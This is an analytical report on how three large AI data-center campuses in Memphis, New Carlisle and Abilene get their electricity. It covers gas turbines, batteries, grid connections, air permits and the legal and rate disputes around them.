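Cleanview also lists $430 million of spending on Tesla's Megapack batteries in 2025. The first batteries at Colossus 2 were connected by September 8, 2025, before the first cluster. A satellite image from July 2026 shows 720 Megapacks, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center hub*, and company and utility executives have called the installation the largest in the country. How much power the batteries can deliver is uncertain, because Cleanview's figures for Colossus 1 imply about 1 MW per Megapack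 in one place and nearly 2 MW in another. The total would therefore be between roughly 700 and 1,400 MW.

Knuhtsen and colleagues reported in early November that SpaceX was already installing more batteries at Colossus 2, with 5.9 gigawatt-hours of storage. A full charge would run the whole campus at its peak of 1,744 MW for about 3.4 hours, or replace 1 GW of outside supply for almost six. While the campus made all its own power, batteries had to cover for any turbine that failed until another could take over. With a grid connection, they also let the campus draw less power from the grid without stopping the computers.

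### The dispute over the temporary turbines

The arrangement depended on a letter that the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) sent the company on July 29, 2025, three days before the first turbines arrived. Mississippi requires air permits for stationary sources of pollution, but MDEQ told the company that the turbines would count as "mobile sources". In its view, a turbine was exempt if it stayed on its trailer and left within 12 months.

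MDEQ also asked the company to limit pollution with controls suited to portable machines. Fourteen of the 69 turbines have catalytic systems like those at Colossus 1. The other 55 use purified water to cool the flame so that less nitrogen oxide forms.

Opponents considered the exemption a misreading of federal law. According to Cleanview, the Southern Environmental Law Center argues that a turbine on a trailer is stationary because it can't propel itself. The NAACP adds that dozens of turbines running together form a single power plant, whether or not they are on trailers. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency weakened Mississippi's position by stating that temporary turbines may still need permits if they exceed federal emissions thresholds, but MDEQ left the exemption in place.

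The NAACP gave formal notice of a lawsuit on February 13, 2026, and sued xAI and MZX Tech on April 14, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The NAACP asked the court to order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026) reports that the complaint described at least 27 turbines that could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. xAI already had 37 turbines, according to the state's list. In October the plaintiffs' lawyers put the potential emissions at more than 5,000 tons. Both emissions figures are for what the plant could emit, and actual emissions depend on how hard xAI runs it.

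On May 6 the NAACP asked for an emergency order to stop the unpermitted pollution during the case. xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines. The capacity figures support this claim, since the campus had no other large source of power.

In June, the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side and have it dismissed, arguing that enforcing the law is the executive branch's job and that shutting down Colossus 2's power would harm national security. A Pentagon official said in a sworn declaration that Grok is one of only four proprietary frontier models currently able to support national-security work. Mississippi's governor warned that an injunction could disrupt the state's economy.

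### A permit for 41 turbines and a timetable for 69

On March 11, 2026, after about seven months of review, Mississippi's permit board allowed MZX Tech to build a permanent plant with 41 stationary turbines on the same site. Cleanview lists 17 units of 16.5 MW, 16 of 35 MW and 8 of 50 MW, which add up to about 1,240 MW. More than 300 people came to the public hearing, and every speaker opposed the permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center appealed in April, and Mississippi later upheld the permit, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026).

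The permanent turbines were supposed to replace the temporary ones before their 12 months ran out, but supply-chain problems delayed them. On July 30, 2026, two days before the first temporary units reached the limit, the state and MZX Tech signed the agreed order. It allows 13 turbines, all with catalytic controls, to stay beyond a year, until December 31, 2026. The others must each shut down within 12 months of arriving:

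| Retirement dates | Turbines | Rated capacity |
|---|---|---|
| August 18–28, 2026 | 11 | 290 MW |
| December 17, 2026 | 2 | 55 MW |
| December 31, 2026 | 14 | 231 MW |
| March 23 – July 14, 2027 | 42 | 1,200 MW |

The order bars new mobile turbines after July 15. xAI brought in the last nine, together rated at 270 MW, in the week ending that day. It must report retirements to MDEQ every two weeks and test the emissions of the 14 turbines with catalysts. In return, the state agreed that running the fleet without permits had not violated Mississippi's permitting rules.

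That concession may carry little weight in federal court. On October 30, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the NAACP's suit and ruled that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts. Brown accepted that MDEQ had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but held that the court did not have to follow that view. Brown also upheld the NAACP's standing to sue (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*) and rejected xAI's argument that such citizen suits are unconstitutional.

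The Justice Department had lost a similar argument 11 days earlier. On October 19 Brown let the government join the case, but found nothing in the Clean Air Act that allows it to end a citizen suit on its own. An appeals court had just refused to pause the proceedings, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement from the plaintiffs' lawyers at Earthjustice. Moltzen (2026) reported in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that the department then filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that the government does have this power.

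The October rulings settle the main legal question in the NAACP's favor for now, but they don't impose penalties or shut down any turbines. The suit hasn't visibly slowed the campus. xAI added 42 of the 69 turbines after the NAACP's notice, including 32 after the NAACP sued.

Penalties alone might not have changed that. The maximum would be about $45 million a year if the court treated the plant as one violation, or $8.6 million a day if it counted each of the 69 turbines separately. Anthropic's contract for computing capacity at both Memphis campuses brings in about $41 million a day. An order to shut down the turbines would have been far more serious, at least until the campus had another source of power.

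Neighbors filed a class action over the constant noise, which a $7 million sound wall has done little to reduce. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that Musk is trying to buy hundreds of nearby homes, partly to settle the noise complaints and partly to house construction workers.

### The TVA connection

TVA's board approved a grid supply for the campus on August 20, 2026. The press release from TVA (2026) lists only the approval of a "Load Greater than 100 megawatts", with no customer named. The Memphis Commercial Appeal identified the customer as MZX Tech, according to Voltgrid News. TVA has not published the size of the load. The board has to vote on any load above 100 MW, so this one could be 110 MW or 1,000 MW.

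MZX Tech will buy directly from TVA instead of going through MLGW. SpaceXAI agreed to build the necessary transmission lines and transformers, so it largely controlled the timing. MZX Tech will also pay a new data center rate that the board adopted at the same meeting. TVA's chief financial officer, Tom Rice, expects this rate to be about 10% higher on average than what data centers paid before, Nashville Scene reported, and data centers above 5 MW will pay an extra charge for the capacity they commit to.

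The campus had drawn very little from the grid until then. The Commercial Appeal reported that MLGW supplied less than 160 MW in total to the two Memphis campuses. If Colossus 1 took the 150 MW that its first new substation can deliver, less than 10 MW remained for Tulane Road. The 160 MW figure also casts doubt on the 300 MW of grid power that Cleanview attributes to Colossus 1, unless it measures the power the campuses used rather than the power available to them.

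On November 29, Musk posted that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to TVA "at half a megavolt" (500 kilovolts) and that the link would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power". TVA publicly replied "Welcome aboard, SpaceX" and said large-scale battery storage on the site would help keep the grid reliable. In that post, TVA confirmed the connection but did not give its capacity or schedule.

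Focal News reported on December 1 that the campus was already drawing power from TVA. It repeated the figure of nearly a gigawatt but attributed it to Musk. Neither TVA nor SpaceX immediately answered its questions about the expected peak load. The safest reading is that the link exists, that TVA has approved at least 100 MW, and that the rest of the gigawatt is Musk's claim. His number is plausible, since MLGW had studied supplies of up to 1.1 GW and a 500-kilovolt line has far more capacity than 100 MW would require.

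Musk's post came only 101 days after the board's vote. At Colossus 1, the first 150 MW from the new substation came 175 days after the vote. SpaceX had presumably ordered its equipment and started work well before August.

The actual size of the grid connection matters because the temporary turbines are being phased out. On January 1, 2027, the remaining 42 will have an expected output of 1,197 MW, against a peak need of 1,744 MW. A full gigawatt from TVA would close that gap. With those turbines, it would also cover the 2,143 MW the campus would need to run the 1,531 MW of IT power that Epoch AI projects. The last temporary turbine must stop by July 14, 2027. If all 41 permanent turbines are running by then, a gigawatt from the grid would still be enough for the projected campus. With only 100 MW from the grid, the permanent turbines could support about 957 MW of IT power, less than Colossus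 2 already has.

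## Amazon's Project Rainier at New Carlisle: many similar buildings on a utility grid

Amazon's largest AI campus covers 1,200 acres of former farmland near New Carlisle, a small town in northern Indiana. Amazon has built 18 similar data centers there from scratch since 2024, and they run on electricity from the local utility, Indiana Michigan Power (I&M). Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) puts the campus at 1,037 MW of IT power from October 2026.

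Project Rainier is a computing cluster that Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), built for Anthropic from its own Trainium2 chips. AWS announced the project in December 2024, according to Data Centre Magazine's *AWS*. Amazon describes the cluster as spread over several American sites, including the one in St. Joseph County, where New Carlisle is. The New Carlisle campus is itself often called Project Rainier.

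In October 2025, Amazon declared Project Rainier fully operational with nearly half a million Trainium2 chips. Those chips appear to have been in Indiana. AWS's chief executive said in an interview that month that about 500,000 were running there, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported nearly 500,000 in the campus's seven buildings.

SiliconANGLE also reported that the campus would pass a million chips by the end of 2025, but it probably did not. Epoch AI estimates that the first seven buildings hold 300,000 H100e, or about 0.6 per chip. At that ratio, the 471,000 H100e it records for late December would be about 785,000 chips. Amazon forecast that Anthropic's Claude models would run on more than a million Trainium2 chips, but did not say where. Its campus in Madison County, Mississippi, could have supplied the rest. New Carlisle alone reached the equivalent of a million chips in March 2026.

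### From farmland to first power

Epoch AI's satellite images show crews clearing the northern part of the site on February 9, 2024, and the southern part on June 10. Press reports date the start of construction several months later. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) gives September 2024, and Utility Dive reported in November that AWS had broken ground in October. The later dates probably refer to the buildings rather than the earthworks.

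The first seven buildings had roofs by about January 2025. Amazon has not published a switch-on date. DataCenterNews says all seven were running within seven months of the start of construction, which would mean April 2025. Epoch AI uses June 23 as the date, because the roofs had been complete for more than five months by then. First power therefore probably came in the spring of 2025, though Amazon did not publicly confirm the chips until October.

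June 23 was 500 days after the first clearing. xAI reached first power at Colossus 1 in less than three months, but it had a finished building and started with a few tens of megawatts, while Amazon's first recorded step was 398 MW.

Amazon announced a price of $11 billion for the campus, while Epoch AI estimates that it has cost $39.3 billion so far. The two figures probably cover different things. Epoch AI's cost model allows $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power for land, buildings and utility works, which comes to $12.4 billion at New Carlisle. Most of the rest of its estimate is for servers and chips.

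### Eighteen buildings in four blocks

Epoch AI's timeline runs as follows, with facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2.

| Date | Buildings added | Computing capacity (H100e) | IT power | Peak facility power | Ramp rate since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 23, 2025 | 1–7 | 300,000 | 398 MW | 478 MW | – |
| December 23, 2025 | 8–11 | 471,000 | 626 MW | 751 MW | 38 MW a month |
| March 23, 2026 | 12–16 | 686,000 | 910 MW | 1,092 MW | 96 MW a month |
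| October 19, 2026 | 17–18 | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 1,244 MW | 18 MW a month |
| March 17, 2028 (projected) | 19–32 | 1,746,000 | 1,925 MW | 2,310 MW | 52 MW a month |

Each of the first 16 buildings adds about 57 MW of IT power. The Indiana Department of Environmental Management's air permit for the northern site, *Notice of Decision* (2025), approves 234 diesel generators of 2.75 MW each and nine smaller "house" generators. That suggests nine buildings with 26 large generators each, or 71.5 MW of backup per building. At a peak PUE of 1.2, a 57 MW building needs about 68 MW, so each one could run on its own generators.

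The satellite images fit this interpretation. Buildings 1–7, 17 and 18 appear to form the northern group, and buildings 8–16 the southern one, with nine in each.

Most of the buildings also have their own cooling, which draws in outside air instead of relying on a central chiller plant. Amazon can therefore open a building once that building's equipment and utility supply are ready, while crews are still roofing the next one. With a shared power or cooling plant, a delay in one piece of equipment could hold up several buildings. Repeating the design also lets the company order the same equipment many times and move crews from one building to the next.

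The drawback is that capacity arrives in batches. Between June and December 2025, crews finished the roofs of all the buildings through number 16, yet Epoch AI recorded no new capacity until late December. Buildings 8–11 took more than seven months to go from finished roofs to operation, longer than the five months Epoch AI normally assumes.

Amazon may well have opened the buildings one at a time. They appear in blocks partly because Epoch AI dates each group by comparing it with earlier ones at the same stage. For buildings 12–16, it saw a few unfinished generators on February 9, 2026, and assumed they would be ready by March 23. The ramp rate of 96 MW a month would fall to 72 if the interval since the previous step were a month longer, and rise to 144 if it were a month shorter. The average from June 2025 to October 2026, 40 MW a month, is less sensitive to such errors.

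Epoch AI had expected Buildings 17 and 18 in June 2026, but pushed its estimate back four months after a June 3 image showed generators and cooling equipment still under construction. The March block had already taken the campus past a gigawatt of facility power, about two months later than Epoch AI originally forecast.

### Why a megawatt does less computing here

By IT power New Carlisle is the second-largest AI campus in the world, but it is third by computing capacity. The end-of-November estimates from Epoch AI allow a direct comparison:

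| Campus | IT power | Computing capacity (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 789 |
| Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |

The reason is the chips. Epoch AI assumes practically the same power overhead for Trainium servers as for Nvidia's recent ones, so in its estimates the whole gap comes from how much arithmetic each chip does per watt. The first 16 buildings get about 754 H100e from a megawatt, slightly more than the 720 or so that xAI got from the H100s at Colossus 1. Trainium2 is thus close to Nvidia's older generation in efficiency and well behind the newer one. (If Amazon's servers have less overhead than that, the real gap is smaller.)

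H100e also doesn't reflect a chip's memory speed or price, and a company that designs its own chips can accept a larger electricity bill if it saves enough on hardware.

Buildings 17 and 18, the newest, added 132,000 H100e for 127 MW, or about 1,040 H100e per megawatt. Epoch AI projects almost the same ratio for buildings 19–32, where it assumes Amazon will use its next chip, Trainium3. The figures therefore imply that buildings 17 and 18 also have newer chips, although Epoch AI's description of the campus names only Trainium2. The two buildings also differ from the older ones in having more power, about 63 MW each, and separate cooling units beside them. Epoch AI expects Amazon's standard air-cooled design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

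### Electricity from Indiana Michigan Power

I&M, a subsidiary of American Electric Power (AEP), serves about 482,000 customers in Indiana. The Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission's *Order of the Commission* (2026) gives 182 MW as 5% of I&M's average peak demand in 2022–2024, which puts the average peak at about 3,640 MW. At full load, the New Carlisle campus as it stands now would need 1,244 MW, about a third of that peak. The finished campus would need 2,310 MW, or 63%.

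I&M has signed service agreements for about 3,400 MW of large loads in Indiana. The order does not break this total down by customer, and neither Amazon's share nor a year-by-year load schedule for the campus is public. DataCenterNews reports that the site will eventually draw 2,200 MW. If Amazon has contracted for that full amount, it accounts for almost two-thirds of the total. The rest would include Google's data center in Fort Wayne.

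I&M expects its system-wide peak demand in Indiana to almost double between 2025 and 2030. It will need another 4,034 MW of generating capacity by 2030.

Little of the new generation could have supplied the first gigawatt. The commission approved I&M's plan for acquiring that generation only in January 2026, when New Carlisle already had 626 MW of IT power, and the approval set limits without authorizing any particular plant. Until then, the campus must have run mostly on existing power plants, either I&M's own or others on the regional grid. Amazon may have been able to do without gas turbines mainly because the grid near New Carlisle could deliver several hundred megawatts in 2025, while the Memphis utility was still building a substation for 150 MW.

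The plan allows for:

- up to 3,000 MW of plants that can run on demand, subject to a related case, including at most 1,650 MW of new simple-cycle gas turbines
- up to 1,500 MW of solar, wind and battery storage, with a target of 500 MW of each in the 2026 call for bids
- no newly built combined-cycle plants

I&M has also arranged to buy 840 MW of capacity from an existing gas plant at Lawrenceburg, Indiana, for six years from June 2028. According to the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission's *Order of the Commission* (2024), the purchase will replace I&M's remaining unit at the Rockport power station, which will retire by the end of 2028, and I&M chose an existing plant to avoid the risk of construction delays.

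### The dispute over electricity rates

If a utility builds power plants for a data center that later shrinks or closes, its other customers can end up paying for plants they don't need. In November 2024 I&M reached a settlement with AWS, Google, Microsoft and consumer advocates that requires new large customers to make long-term financial commitments. The companies also agreed to give $500,000 a year each for five years to a community-aid association, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indiana ratepayer advocates hail ‘landmark’ settlement with data centers, utility company*. The commitments to pay for service matter far more than these contributions, which total $2.5 million for Amazon, a tiny amount next to the cost of the campus.

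The state commission ruled on the settlement in early 2025 (Indiana Michigan Power, 2025). The dispute resumed that September, when I&M filed its generation plan. According to Earthjustice's *Indiana Utility I&M Proposes More Than $7 Billion Generation Plan*, opponents said the plan would cost more than $7 billion and that ordinary customers would be "forced to subsidize" large technology companies. They also calculated that gas plants would generate 85% of the electricity under the plan.

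The Citizens Action Coalition, a consumer group that had signed the earlier settlement, wanted large customers to pay at least 80% of the cost of the new plants and to post collateral before they received power. The cities of Fort Wayne and Marion asked that I&M, not its existing customers, cover any costs a departing data center left behind. I&M replied that the 2025 terms already addressed many of these concerns and that regulators would still review each plant separately.

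In December 2025 I&M settled with Amazon, an industrial group and the state's consumer counselor. I&M gave up the new combined-cycle plants, almost doubled the limit for clean energy, and agreed to publish each project's effect on bills and to propose a deadline for collateral. The Citizens Action Coalition and the cities did not oppose the deal.

The settlement leaves open whether households are subsidizing New Carlisle. I&M will defer many of the costs until a later rate case, which must use a test year ending no later than December 2031. The commission will decide in that case how to divide those costs between data centers and other customers.

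### Diesel generators for emergencies

The New Carlisle permits suggest that the generators are for backup rather than stopgap power. The northern site's permit, issued on January 28, 2025, lists only diesel emergency generators, with a combined capacity of 654 MW. The southern site received its permit on May 1, 2025. Global Energy Monitor's *Project Rainier power station* lists another 654 MW of diesel generators there and marks both groups as emergency or backup units.

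Together the generators can supply 1,308 MW, about 5% more than the campus needs at peak. This is unusually full cover for a site of this size. (It is not independent proof of the campus's power, since Epoch AI uses permits in its estimates.)

Amazon told ABC57's *The Real Story* that the grid supplies both halves of the campus. The generators could in principle have powered the whole campus before the grid connection was ready, but Amazon said they run about ten hours a year on average, mostly for tests and maintenance.

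At a site in North Carolina, the utility Duke Energy will run 57 of Amazon's diesel generators as a stopgap for less than a year, until a substation and transmission line are finished, according to S&P Global. The Indiana filings describe no such arrangement. Without the operating logs, the conclusion that Amazon isn't using its Indiana generators this way rests partly on the company's word, but the permits and the lack of any reported long runs are consistent with it.

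Amazon broke the terms of its permits. In June 2026 state regulators notified the company that it had installed two 1,600 kW generators instead of the approved 1,500 kW models, and had started equipment before filing a required affidavit. Temperature sensors in the pollution controls had also failed on four dates in November and December 2025, Parrott (2026) reported in *Amazon data center violates air permits in multiple ways*. Ben Inskeep of the Citizens Action Coalition, which wants a statewide moratorium on data centers, said the violations fit a pattern of noncompliance.

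Amazon said an administrative error was behind the two generators and that it had changed its internal procedures. The state took no legal action but reserved the right to do so after further violations. By September Amazon had applied to change the southern site's permit so that it could add two generators and modify existing ones, according to the Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Notice of 30-Day Period for Public Comment* (2026).

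These violations are a much smaller matter than the dispute in Memphis and Southaven, where opponents objected to running the main power supply without permits. The New Carlisle campus could have kept computing with every generator off, as long as the grid supplied power.

### Fourteen more buildings and the wetland

Amazon plans to add 888 MW of IT power south of the existing buildings, which would bring the campus to 1,925 MW. The site plan in the Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Public Hearing Notice* (2026) shows an AEP substation, a private substation and 14 new data centers, the same number as Epoch AI's buildings 19–32. Global Energy Monitor lists 1,124.5 MW of planned diesel backup for the new data centers, again about 5% more than they would need at peak. Amazon has now applied for 911 generators across New Carlisle.

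The expansion would permanently fill 4.94 acres of wetland and affect 3,986 feet of streams, mostly in small tributaries that Amazon would cover. Amazon applied for state approval in January 2025, then revised its plans and reapplied after talks with regulators and public comments at a hearing that April. It now offers to create 10.2 acres of wetland on the site, preserve another 4.82 acres, and pay for stream restoration elsewhere in the Kankakee River area.

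Grading work in 2025 already disturbed 0.93 acres of the wetland by mistake. Amazon proposes to restore about half an acre. The other 0.43 acres would stay filled, and Amazon must create 2.6 acres of replacement wetland for each of those acres, 30% more than the usual two.

Amazon says its Indiana data centers need no cooling water from October to March and use it for only a few hours on an average day the rest of the year. Across all its data centers, AWS uses 0.15 liters per kilowatt-hour, less than half the industry average of 0.375. At that rate, and with an average draw of 70% of capacity, New Carlisle would use roughly 950 million liters a year. Actual use could be well below that, because northern Indiana is cool for much of the year. These figures address concerns about cooling but not about construction, during which crews pump groundwater out of the excavations and into nearby ditches.

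Epoch AI's March 2028 date for the full campus is a rough projection. It is based on foundations being visible in May 2026 and on buildings 1–16 having taken 22 months to go from a similar stage to operation. But Epoch AI's notes on the June 3 image describe bare land with no building foundations yet. If those notes are right, construction was less advanced than Epoch AI assumed. The state was also still taking comments on the wetland application in July 2026.

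## OpenAI's Abilene site: eight buildings, a Texas grid connection and an on-site gas plant

OpenAI's campus at Abilene, in west Texas, has a large grid connection, as New Carlisle does, and an on-site gas plant. Its eight buildings have 824 MW of IT power and cost about $31.2 billion, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The campus is the first site of Stargate, the data-center program that OpenAI, Oracle and the investor SoftBank announced in January 2025.

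Lancium, a Texas developer, provides the campus's land and electrical infrastructure. Crusoe, a former cryptocurrency miner, builds and owns the data centers. Oracle leases the buildings, installs chips it owns and supplies the computing to OpenAI, which neither owns nor runs the campus. Lancium and Crusoe plan to split the work the same way at a second Texas campus, in Childress County, EnergyCapital HTX reported.

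The developers originally meant to mine cryptocurrency at Abilene, according to *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026). That may explain why the contractor Mortenson began building a 200 MW substation there in May 2022, two years before Crusoe broke ground. Under the first plan for the data center, Oracle would have subleased the buildings to Microsoft, which would then have provided them to OpenAI (Construction Owners).

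### From 103 MW to 824 MW

Crusoe announced a 200 MW first phase that would later expand to 1.2 GW, according to Expansion Solutions. Crews started clearing land for the first two buildings on May 31, 2024, and had finished the first shell by December. Oracle began delivering racks of Nvidia GB200 chips in June 2025. On September 30, Crusoe announced that the first phase was live, and Converge Digest reported that it was already running early training and inference jobs. First power therefore came between June and September.

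Epoch AI's timeline runs as follows, with facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4:

| Date | Buildings added | Computing capacity (H100e) | IT power | Peak facility power | Ramp rate since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | 1 | 127,000 | 103 MW | 144 MW | – |
| December 24, 2025 | 2 | 255,000 | 206 MW | 288 MW | 35 MW a month |
| May 23, 2026 | 3–4 | 509,000 | 412 MW | 577 MW | 42 MW a month |
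| September 10, 2026 | 5–6 | 764,000 | 618 MW | 865 MW | 57 MW a month |
| November 1, 2026 | 7–8 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 1,154 MW | 121 MW a month |

Abilene's first step up in power came 483 days after site clearing began. New Carlisle's first step took a similar time, 500 days, but was almost four times as large. From September 2025 to November 2026, Abilene added an average of 55 MW a month.

The megawatts in this table are more reliable than Epoch AI's usual estimates because Oracle has confirmed them. On September 10, 2026, Oracle co-CEO Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer, with 618 MW, or 75% of the total capacity. That is 103 MW per building and 824 MW for the campus. Magouyrk also said OpenAI had trained its GPT-6 Astra model at Abilene, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*.

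The dates are less certain. Epoch AI first thought that buildings 1 and 2 were both running on September 26, 2025, but later counted only building 1. It dates building 2 to December, based on the completion date in a regulatory filing and supported by satellite images. Chip deliveries suggest that building 2 filled up slightly earlier. Oracle reported in December that the site had received more than 96,000 GB200 chips (Converge Digest), nearly enough for two buildings at the roughly 50,000 per building that Epoch AI assumes.

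The last step, the opening of building 8, is an extrapolation. In March 2026, building 8 looked roughly as building 3 had the previous September. Epoch AI estimated that building 3 opened seven months after that, in April, and so put building 8's opening in early November. But the timeline itself has building 3 opening in late May, which by the same reasoning would move building 8 to about November 18.

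Oracle's delivery rate gives almost the same answer. Oracle delivered 131,000 chips at Abilene from June to August, or about 44,000 a month, so the last 100,000 would take until the second half of November. The final step would then ramp at about 91 MW a month instead of 121.

Both phases were late by a few months. Crusoe had planned to energize the first phase in the first half of 2025, but building 1 wasn't fully running until September, and building 2 was fully running by December. Tom's Hardware gave a completion date of mid-2026 for the other six buildings. By late March 2026, O'Brien was reporting that they would be completed at the end of the year, and they seem to have been finished by then.

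### Five months without a new building

Epoch AI's record shows no new capacity at Abilene between December 24, 2025, and May 23, 2026. On April 22, Oracle still described 200 MW there as operational.

The construction schedule explains most of the pause. Crusoe started the third and fourth buildings around January 2025, roughly eight months after the first two. By Epoch AI's dates, both took the same 16 months from land clearing to operation as building 1. There was also some delay, since a regulatory filing had building 4 due by March 24. Both buildings looked complete from the outside on that date, so the remaining work was probably installing, connecting and testing the racks inside.

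Bad weather explains little of the five-month delay. Insurance Journal (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the incident, that winter conditions in early 2026 damaged or disabled some of the liquid-cooling machinery and took buildings offline for days. The same people said the outage strained relations between Oracle and Crusoe, though both companies said the relationship was strong. The affected buildings were already running, and a few days of downtime can't account for five months. The outage could have slowed the next buildings if Crusoe had to change their cooling equipment.

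Late electrical equipment is a more likely cause of the pause, at least of its first half. The campus needed a second, much larger substation, and Mortenson didn't switch on the first of that substation's five main transformers until December 19, 2025. Mortenson's *Abilene Data Center Development* reports that procurement constraints forced the company to use temporary units for three of the five. All five were running by March 10, 2026.

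Even so, the site probably had enough electricity for buildings 3 and 4 before March. If each new transformer can carry at least 200 MW, the grid connection could deliver 400 MW from December 19. Crusoe finished a gas plant of about 350 MW in January. The two sources would together exceed the 577 MW that four buildings need at peak. A missing feeder line could still have delayed one of the buildings, but a general shortage of power is unlikely. After March 10, the substation could no longer be the cause of a delay.

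That leaves the chips. Oracle's quarterly figures allow a rough count:

| Period | Chips delivered at Abilene |
|---|---|
| Up to December 2025 | more than 96,000 |
| December 2025 – February 2026 | not disclosed |
| March – May 2026 | about 69,000 |
| June – August 2026 | 131,000 |

The spring figure follows from Magouyrk's statement that summer deliveries were 1.9 times those of the quarter before. The three known figures add up to 296,000. Six full buildings would hold about 300,000, so Oracle can have delivered very few chips over the winter. (The remainder is sensitive to the number per building. At 55,000 per building, winter deliveries would be around 34,000.)

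This supports the flat stretch in the satellite record, but it doesn't prove that chips were scarce. Oracle counts chips when it hands them over to the customer, so an unfinished building would produce the same gap. According to Converge Digest, Oracle also says it pays nothing for a large facility until it is complete and fit for use, and buys the equipment afterward, so a late building delays the chips. Staggered construction starts therefore most likely caused the pause, and slow work inside the buildings probably lengthened it somewhat.

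The same figures suggest that the summer's 131,000 chips would fill about 2.6 buildings, so only around 3.4 of the six were full at the end of May. That is about 350 MW of IT power, compared with the 412 MW in Epoch AI's table.

### A grid built for wind farms

Lancium chose west Texas for the region's transmission lines. In 2014, the state completed a network to carry wind power from the Panhandle and west Texas to Dallas, Austin and Houston. Lancium's chief executive, Michael McNamara, reasoned that a point where generators feed power into the network could also supply load, according to S&P Global's *Data center growth in Texas often comes with generation* (2025). He also said that Texas lets a developer submit requests for both load and generation and build the connection itself, which is faster than waiting for a traditional utility.

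The campus has two substations. The older one connects to a 138-kilovolt line of the utility AEP and can deliver 200 MW. Mortenson expanded it in late 2024 by moving in a transformer and other equipment from a nearby substation. The newer one covers 12.5 acres, connects at 345 kilovolts and can deliver 1 GW. Mortenson began work on it in the spring of 2025 and fully energized it in less than a year. One of its transformers is a spare that stays in service, so crews could replace the temporary transformers with permanent ones without long interruptions. Mortenson expected to finish the replacements by October 2026.

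In promotional materials from May 2025, the developers mentioned contracts to secure 1.2 GW of power by the end of that year, according to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used*. The substations reached that capacity about ten weeks late.

The load that the grid operator ERCOT has approved for the campus does not appear to be public, but the substations can carry at most 1,200 MW. All eight buildings would need 1,154 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4, or 1,176 MW using Epoch AI's site-specific estimate of 147 MW per building. By either estimate, the grid connection has almost no room for more than the eight buildings.

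Lancium wants a much larger campus, which McNamara described as covering 10 square miles, with a peak demand of 6 GW, about twice Austin's, and a new 765-kilovolt line to serve it. In slides filed with the Texas utility commission, Lancium argues for such lines by saying that customers will go elsewhere if they can't get gigawatts on time. McNamara also said the company would build a solar project and a battery for the site, each probably the largest in the country.

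### What the gas plant is for

The on-site plant has ten simple-cycle turbines: five Titan 350s from Solar Turbines and five LM2500s from GE Vernova. TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*, from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, puts each LM2500 at 34.1 MW. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* gives 180 MW for the Titans, which makes about 350 MW in all. (Permit documents give 360 MW.)

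According to Cleanview's reading of satellite images, crews began clearing land for the turbines in December 2024 and finished the plant in January 2026. On September 26, 2025, five turbines were in place and five were still under construction. The date the first turbine started is not public.

Sources disagree about the plant's purpose. Cleanview argues the turbines may have been the main supply at first, so that training could start before the full grid connection was ready, and then become backup. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters on a visit in 2025 that "we're burning gas to run this data center". But Crusoe says the site draws primarily from the grid and the turbines are only for backup, and Oracle has also called the plant a backup.

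The dates of the substations mostly support Crusoe and Oracle:

| Period | Peak facility power | Substation capacity | Likely role of the gas plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 144 MW | 200 MW | Not needed at peak |
| October – December 18, 2025 | Up to 288 MW | 200 MW | Possible stopgap, up to 88 MW |
| December 19, 2025 – March 9, 2026 | 288 MW | At least 400 MW | Backup |
| March 10 – November 2026 | 288 MW, rising to 1,154 MW | 1,200 MW | Backup |

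The computers could have needed more power than the grid could supply only in the fall of 2025. Building 2 was filling up, and both buildings at full load would have needed 88 MW more than the old substation could deliver. Three turbines could have covered that. The average shortfall would have been much smaller, since two buildings draw 173 to 231 MW at 60–80% of capacity. Altman's remark suggests that at least some turbines ran around that time, but determining whether they carried part of the load or were being tested would require operating records.

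By the time the gas plant was complete, the grid could supply everything then running at the site. In late March 2026, a thermal image by Floodlight showed one of the plant's ten turbines operating. One turbine could supply only about an eighth of what two buildings need at peak, which suggests it was being tested or providing a small share of the site's power rather than serving as the main supply.

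A pending permit application also suggests that the gas plant is meant for backup. If approved, the permit would let each LM2500 turbine burn diesel for up to 200 hours a year, a little over eight days. That would help if the gas supply failed during an emergency, but it would be little use to a plant that ran all year.

TCEQ's draft *Federal Operating Permit* lists 62 emergency diesel generators with a combined rating of about 170 MW. Together with the gas turbines, they could supply roughly 520 MW of backup power, or 45% of the campus's peak need, compared with 105% at New Carlisle. If the grid failed completely while the computers were at full load, Oracle would have to shut down more than half of them.

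Crusoe says it plans to use the gas plant only for backup, but the permits allow the plant to run continuously, so it could still become a lasting source of power.

### A small permit for a large plant

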